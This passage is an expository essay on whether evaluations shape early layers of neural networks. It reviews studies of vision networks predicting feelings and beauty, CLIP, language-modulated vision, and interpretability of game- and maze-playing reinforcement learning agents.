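In psychology, perceptual learning is a lasting change in perception that comes from practice or exposure, and it doesn't require any influence from beliefs or wishes. The early features a model forms in pre-training most resemble this. Pre-training adjusts the early layers to reduce errors in predicting text, which doesn't require the model to evaluate anything itself. For example, a layer that marks "cruel" as negative has learned a regularity in how people write.

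Preference training is a harder case because values do drive the change. At the start, though, those values belong to the people who ranked the replies. Cognitive penetration is supposed to be an influence of the perceiver's own mental states, whereas if a teacher trains a child to notice rudeness, the child's perception may change because of what the teacher values.

The network's own evaluations could still affect its early layers, because late layers help shape early ones during training. If layer 20 already holds an evaluation that affects the reply, preference training may change layer 3 to supply the information that evaluation uses. This influence would not meet the condition that the effect occur in a single run with fixed weights, but it would be the kind of diachronic influence that Churchland thought mattered for people.

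Researchers could test whether preference training changes how a model interprets events by training two copies of one base model on the same pairs of replies. For one copy, they would swap the preferred and rejected labels on every pair that praises or condemns somebody. Both copies would then read the same story about a nurse who fails to give a painkiller for no stated reason. If the copies differ only in how harshly they judge her, preference training has changed their verdicts. If the copy trained to condemn also represents the omission as deliberate at a layer before the verdict appears, and later layers use that representation, the training has changed the model's interpretation of what happened.

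## Do vision networks and reward-trained agents carry value in their early visual layers?

Language models learn from text that is full of praise and blame, so human evaluations can enter their early layers during pre-training. Networks trained only to name objects in photographs don't see such text, and agents that learn to play video games don't either. But the agents are trained with a reward, which changes their visual layers as well as their later ones. If any early visual layers carry value, those of reward-trained agents are likely to.

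### What fits in a small patch

Most of the image networks in these studies are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly the filter responds at each place. A single unit in that map depends on only a patch of the picture. If a filter is *k* units wide, and neighbouring units in the layer below are *j* pixels apart in the picture, the width of the patch at layer *l* is

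*r*(*l*) = *r*(*l* − 1) + (*k* − 1) × *j*

VGG-16, a widely used network for recognising objects, has 13 convolutional layers with filters three units wide, then three layers that draw on the whole picture. After every two or three convolutional layers it merges neighbouring units, which doubles *j* and widens the patch a little more. For a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives:

| Convolutional layer | Width of the patch in pixels | Share of the picture |
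|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 14 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 24 | 1% |
| 8 | 60 | 7% |
| 13 | 196 | 77% |

A unit in layer 4 responds to a 14-pixel patch, which can show an edge, a colour or a bit of fur. *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* describes early convolutional layers as encoding line segments and local colour contrasts, and the last ones as encoding things as complex as whole faces. Whether a nurse is comforting a patient or holding him down depends on how distant parts of the picture relate, so no unit in layer 4 can detect it. Even the whole picture may not be enough, because a photograph of a nurse holding a syringe looks the same whether the drug will relieve the patient or trigger an allergy.

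A probe trained on a whole layer can use all the patches at once. It can add up how much red a picture contains, much as a word-counting classifier adds up words, but it can't easily tell from separate patches whether a hand is stroking a face or striking it. (Vision transformers are less restricted, because their attention blocks can combine distant patches from the first layer.)

### Predicting feelings layer by layer

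The best-known network for emotions in pictures is EmoNet, which Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*. According to *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which used EmoNet to model brain activity during a film, they built it by retraining an object-recognition network with five convolutional layers to sort scenes into 20 emotion categories. Kragel and colleagues tested it on more than 25,000 images and films, and it distinguished 11 emotions accurately. Its output also predicted how pleasant people found a picture. Kragel and colleagues suggest that general pleasantness may be built from features for specific emotions such as disgust and fear. The language models that seemed to identify disgust from a general negative signal worked in the opposite order.

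EmoNet learned from emotion labels, so it can't show how much emotional information object recognition provides by itself. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, surveyed 180 networks, most trained only on pictures and none trained to predict feelings. They used 900 photographs that hundreds of people had rated for arousal (how stirring a picture is), valence and beauty. For every layer of every network, they fitted a regression to the average ratings of all but one photograph, then used it to predict the rating of the one left out.

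Among 72 networks trained to recognise objects, the best layer's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.69 for arousal, 0.66 for valence and 0.75 for beauty. Conwell and colleagues converted these figures into a share of the variance that any model could explain. They squared the correlation and divided it by the square of the ratings' reliability, which is how well the average from one half of the raters predicts the average from the other half. For valence:

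0.663² / 0.992² ≈ 0.45

The typical network therefore accounted for a little under half of the explainable variance in valence. The best purely visual network accounted for 73 per cent across all the ratings.

The most accurate layers were very late, at relative depths of 0.93 to 0.96, and 0.89 for a second set of pictures. Accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, and the correlation increased by 0.42 on average from the first layer to the last, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the single most accurate layer.

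Late layers seem to predict feelings best because they recognise things. No untrained network outperformed its trained version. Conwell and colleagues also compared 24 networks that had the same design and training pictures but learned different tasks, such as finding edges or estimating depth. The two that had learned to recognise objects and scenes predicted feelings best.

*Less is more* (2025) found a similar pattern in VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. Deeper layers explained more of the variance in beauty ratings, from 0 per cent in the shallow layers to 13.3 per cent in the deep ones.

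### Colour and texture as a baseline

In vision, the counterpart of the lexical floor is how well simple image statistics predict preferences without a network. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences* reports that such statistics predict both how long infants look at paintings and how much adults like them. Infants are presumably not responding to a painting's subject. An early layer that predicts beauty may be using the same colours and edges.

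Li, Chen and Kuo (2024), in *Differential Behavioral Manifestations in Emotional versus Neutral Scene Perception*, controlled for this at each layer of VGG-16. They asked 35 people to rate 192 negative and 192 neutral scenes for valence and arousal. Then they tested whether scenes with similar ratings also produced similar activations, after taking account of colour and of "gist", a summary of a scene's overall layout:

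unique share of emotion = *R*²(emotion, colour, gist) − *R*²(colour, gist)

Here *R*² is the share of the differences between activations that the listed properties explain together. Colour explained the most at layer 1, and gist peaked at layer 8. From layer 4 onwards, the emotion ratings uniquely explained a larger share for negative scenes than for neutral ones.

The result at layer 4, a quarter of the way through VGG-16, may not be evidence of early evaluation. Each unit there receives input from only 0.4 per cent of the picture, and the two controls may miss fine textures such as fur or broken skin. People probably also rated the neutral scenes more alike, which would leave less variation in the ratings to explain.

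Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, removed colour by showing VGG-16 greyscale pictures. They looked for channels that responded most to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures in two separate collections. Every layer had some of these channels, but selectivity was weak in the early layers. The trained network consistently had more of them than an untrained one only from about layer 5 onward.

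They then gave the network a new output layer and trained it to recognise unpleasant pictures. Switching off the channels selective for such pictures cut its score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.62 to 0.13 on one collection and from 0.67 to 0.41 on the other. These were the largest drops at any layer, and the effect was stronger in deep layers than in early ones. Switching off random channels hardly changed the score. The selective channels evidently carry information about unpleasant pictures, but switching off channels that detected snakes or wounds would also lower the score.

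One result does favour the earliest layers. *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* measured how few units respond strongly to a picture and compared this with people's judgements of the picture's beauty. For one collection of faces, sparsity at the second convolutional layer explained 17.5 per cent of the variance in beauty, but sparsity at a much deeper layer explained only 0.3 per cent. Units in such an early layer respond to only a few pixels each, so a sparse response may simply reflect smooth skin or a plain background. The relationship also varied widely between collections and layers.

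Still, these findings suggest a third possibility, in which a picture's appeal depends partly on how much energy every layer uses, and no layer has to represent that appeal. According to one theory of aesthetics, people enjoy what is easy to process. *Less is more* similarly argues that people like pictures more when the visual system spends less energy on them.

### Whose evaluation does the regression contain?

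Conwell and colleagues chose these networks because, in their view, such networks see without feeling anything. Their regressions could predict feelings anyway because they learned from human ratings. Suppose a late layer has one unit for snakes, with activity *s*, and one for sunsets, with activity *u*. A regression fitted to average ratings might arrive at

predicted pleasantness = 4 − 2*s* + 2*u*

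The minus sign comes from raters who dislike snakes. Ratings from a snake enthusiast would turn it into a plus without any change to the network. Conwell and colleagues fit separate regressions to individual people. Predictions for beauty correlated with one person's ratings at 0.43 on average, with a range from slightly below zero to 0.67.

A better test is whether a regression transfers between kinds of picture. If a layer represented beauty regardless of subject, a regression trained on faces should also work on landscapes and animals. Predictions from regressions trained on the faces in one collection correlated at only 0.06 with beauty ratings in the other. Regressions trained on landscapes reached 0.45 to 0.47 on the other collection's landscapes. The regressions seem to have learned what makes a face or a landscape attractive rather than a general representation of beauty.

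Among the 900 photographs, the networks did worst on those of people (0.61, compared with 0.76 for landscapes), and greater disagreement among raters about people explained only part of the gap. In the other collection, the networks did best on faces (0.88), but raters judged those only for beauty. Moral evaluation mostly concerns what people do to each other, so object recognition may predict it less well than the overall results suggest.

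A viewer can like a painting that is full of negative emotion. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, give the example of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. They scanned the brains of six people who each rated 1,000 paintings, and predicted each person's liking from a weighted sum of features. Some features were simple, such as average hue, and others came from human annotators, such as how concrete or dynamic the painting was.

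VGG-16, retrained to predict how much people like paintings, represented features such as hue and concreteness without being trained on them. Hue and saturation were harder to decode in deeper layers, while concreteness and dynamism were easier. In the human brain, visual areas also represented these features, but liking correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, far from the visual areas. This fits the idea that describing a painting and valuing it are separate steps, although brain scans of this kind are too slow to show their order.

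Conwell and colleagues go further and conclude that perception may shape people's feelings far more than many theories suggest. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because recognising a snake would predict fear just as well if the fear came from a later thought about being bitten.

### Image encoders that learn from captions

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to match pictures with their captions. The best CLIP image encoder accounted for 87 per cent of the explainable variance in the ratings, 14 points more than the best purely visual network. Captions such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset" contain evaluations, so human values could have entered the image encoder through training.

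But CLIP was also trained on 400 million captioned pictures, while many of the other models were trained on little more than a million. To separate the effect of captions from that of more data, Conwell and colleagues compared a family of models trained on the same pictures. Training on captions explained 4 to 5 points more than purely visual training in the small and large models, but no more in the medium-sized one. Combining both kinds of training worked best. Captions therefore probably help, but they account for only part of CLIP's lead. The figures on depth come from networks trained without captions, so they don't show at which layer CLIP registers emotion, let alone harm.

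In many models that answer questions about pictures, such an encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which a language model processes together with the words. The encoder's activations depend only on the pixels and the encoder's weights, so telling the model that the nurse is cruel doesn't change them.

The sentence can still affect the picture's vectors inside the language model, but in a standard transformer this happens only if the sentence comes before the picture in the prompt. Information about a scene's mood also seems to reach these vectors late, since models judged mood better when Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the image tokens, copying their vectors from later layers into earlier ones.

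### Letting words into early vision

Some designs do let words change the early visual layers. De Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, took an image network that had already learned to recognise objects and froze its weights. Such a network standardises each channel's response, then multiplies it by a learned scale *γ* and adds a learned shift *β*. De Vries and colleagues added a small module that reads a question about the picture and adjusts both numbers for every channel. If *z* is the standardised response, the channel's output becomes

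(*γ* + Δ*γ*) × *z* + (*β* + Δ*β*)

Suppose a channel responds to red, with *z* = 2, *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0. Its output is normally 2. A question about a red shirt could set Δ*γ* to 0.5 and raise the output to 3, while a question about the number of chairs could set Δ*γ* to −1 and reduce the output to 0.

The network has four stages, each made up of many layers. De Vries and colleagues tested how much the modulation helped when they applied it to the last stage only, then to more and more of the earlier ones. One test asked open questions about photographs. In the other, a guessing game, the network had to answer yes-or-no questions about an object in a picture:

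| Stages that the question modulates | Accuracy on open questions | Error rate in the guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.12% | 29.92% |
| 4 | 57.68% | 26.42% |
| 3 and 4 | 58.29% | 25.24% |
| 2 to 4 | 58.32% | 25.31% |
| All | 58.56% | 25.06% |

The last stage accounted for 64 per cent of the total gain on the open questions and 72 per cent in the guessing game. The first two stages together accounted for 11 and 4 per cent. Gains this small could come from chance variation between training runs, so the evidence that early modulation helps is weak. *Modulating Bottom-Up and Top-Down Visual Processing via Language-Conditional Filters* (2020) makes a stronger claim, based on two other tasks, that applying language during bottom-up processing is important for relating words to low-level visual cues.

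In this architecture, the question given to the network can change its early visual activations within a single run, even though the pixels and frozen weights stay the same. An ordinary image encoder rules out this kind of influence. It resembles someone looking for a red shirt in a drawer, so whether it counts as penetration depends on the dispute about attention. A question is also not an evaluation. To test for penetration by values, researchers could instead feed the module a representation of "good" or "bad" and probe the later visual layers for a fact, such as whether the nurse is raising the syringe or putting it down.

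### Good news and bad news in a video game

In reward-trained agents, the visual layers learn from success and failure. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which it must dodge saws and moving enemies to reach a coin, the only reward, at the end of each level. From each frame, the network computes probabilities for its next action and a value function, which estimates future reward and in this game is roughly the chance of finishing the level. The network's last layer therefore gives an explicit evaluation by the game's standard.

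Hilton and colleagues found features for coins, saws and enemies in the third of five convolutional layers. Three more layers follow the convolutional ones, so these features are 3/8 of the way through the network. Each unit in the third layer receives input from a patch 24 pixels wide in a 64-pixel frame, which is large enough for an object but not for the whole scene. The features in the lower layers seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colour.

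The researchers then divided the value estimate among the third layer's features, so that the contributions summed to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with that layer's activations set to zero. Coins usually raised the estimate and saws usually lowered it, which Hilton and colleagues describe as good and bad news. But these terms describe a feature's effect on the output. If later layers compute the value as 0.9 − 0.1*s*, where *s* is the activity of a saw feature, that feature is bad news even if it represents only that a saw is there.

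The network's mistakes also show that how it identifies objects affects its value estimate. In one frame, it misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent. In another, it misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a saw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent.

To test the saw feature, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use it. The agent then failed because of saws in 12.8 per cent of levels, up from 0.4 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent failed in 32 per cent of levels when saws were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The edit confirms that the feature matters but can't show whether it carries value, because an agent that no longer detected saws would run into them, and so would one that detected them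 but no longer rated them as bad.

Even a clear contribution to the value estimate can mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. When researchers later moved the coin elsewhere, the agent behaved more as if its goal were to reach the end of the level than to get the coin.

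### Cheese in a maze

The same problem is sharper in a maze-solving network trained with a piece of cheese always in or near the top right-hand corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network marked the position of the cheese.

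Replacing the activity of these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's most likely move at a fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11 per cent. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

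Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal. They show that the network uses the channels, but "goal" could mean a place the agent values or just the place where the cheese is. The second reading fits the evidence better. When the researchers copied in activity from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese, as it often ignored real cheese in such places. It also ignored some of the marks they created by hand. The channels seem to represent where the cheese is, and later layers seem to determine whether the agent goes there.

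That choice depends partly on visual layout, since the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would fetch it even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps along the path. A channel that represented how attractive the cheese was should therefore respond more weakly when the agent is about to ignore the cheese. Researchers could test this by comparing mazes in which the cheese is equally far away but the agent makes different choices.

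### Keys in a fixed order

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game with several targets. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. Its network has eight layers, five of them convolutional. A linear probe for the current target was already 97 per cent accurate at the second layer, a relative depth of 0.25. Near the end of the network, the target became harder to decode, while the direction of the next move became easier to decode.

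This looks like a goal in the first third of a network. But because the order never changes, a probe can infer the target from the keys that are still on the screen. Let *B*, *G* and *R* be 1 if the blue, green or red key is present and 0 if it is gone. A linear probe could use these scores:

| Possible target | Score |
|---|---|
| Blue key | 4*B* |
| Green key | 2*G* |
| Red key | *R* |
| Gem | 0.5 |

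The highest score always identifies the right target, even if the layer encodes only which colours are present. The first layer may already encode this, because several of its channels detected a particular key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, although the probe on the whole layer did no better than chance. A properly trained probe could have used those channels, so the sudden improvement at the second layer probably comes from a problem with the first layer's probe.

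The agent has something like a preference for the blue key. In a maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding one constant to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94 per cent of the time. The same kind of change at the first layer sent it to the gem in up to 50 per cent of runs, far more often than changes at later layers did. The thesis summary suggests that early interventions bypass the learned preference, but shifting every activation in the first layer might also make the keys harder to detect.

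The best candidate for a value signal is a pattern in the later convolutional layers. Strongly negative activity marks the places the agent still has to visit, and it moves towards zero at each place once the agent has collected what was there. Setting the activity to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze always sent the agent down the remaining arm. The agent still avoided the altered arms after the objects swapped places, so the signal marks a place as worth visiting whatever object is there. However, a key disappears from the screen when the agent collects it, so the signal could be changing because the picture changes.

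### Changing the reward but not the picture

To separate value from location, researchers need to change an object's value while keeping its appearance the same. These agents keep no memory from one frame to the next, so with fixed weights the same frame always produces the same activations. A new reward can change how the visual layers respond to a frame only if the agent is trained further.

One experiment would train an agent in mazes that contain cheese, which earns points, and a bell, which costs points. The researchers would then retrain a copy with the two rewards swapped and show both versions the same pictures:

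| What a channel does after the swap | What it probably represents |
|---|---|
| It marked the cheese before and still does | The location of one object |
| It marked the cheese before and now marks the bell | The location of whatever earns points |
| It marks both objects before and after | Anything that affects the reward |

Both objects have to affect the agent's score in both versions. If the cheese stopped earning points, the agent would no longer need to know where it was, so its channel might fade even if it encoded only location, and could be mistaken for a value channel. An agent that loses points for touching the cheese has to locate it about as precisely as one that gains them.

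Even a channel that followed the points would show only a diachronic influence. A synchronic influence requires the agent to receive its goal separately from the picture, as a robot does when it follows written instructions. Whether the goal can then affect the early visual layers depends on where the instruction enters the network. If it joins the picture after the image encoder, those layers must process the same picture identically whether the instruction is "fetch the painkillers" or "keep away from the painkillers". If it modulates every layer, as in the design by de Vries and colleagues, their processing can vary with the instruction.

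Researchers could give a robot of the second kind both instructions with the same camera image and probe its visual layers for the distance to the bottle. Balcetis and Dunning's gift card experiment raised the possibility that people see a thing as nearer when they want it. The robot would show an equivalent effect if its visual layers represented the bottle as nearer when the instruction was to fetch it, and its grasp fell short by the same amount.
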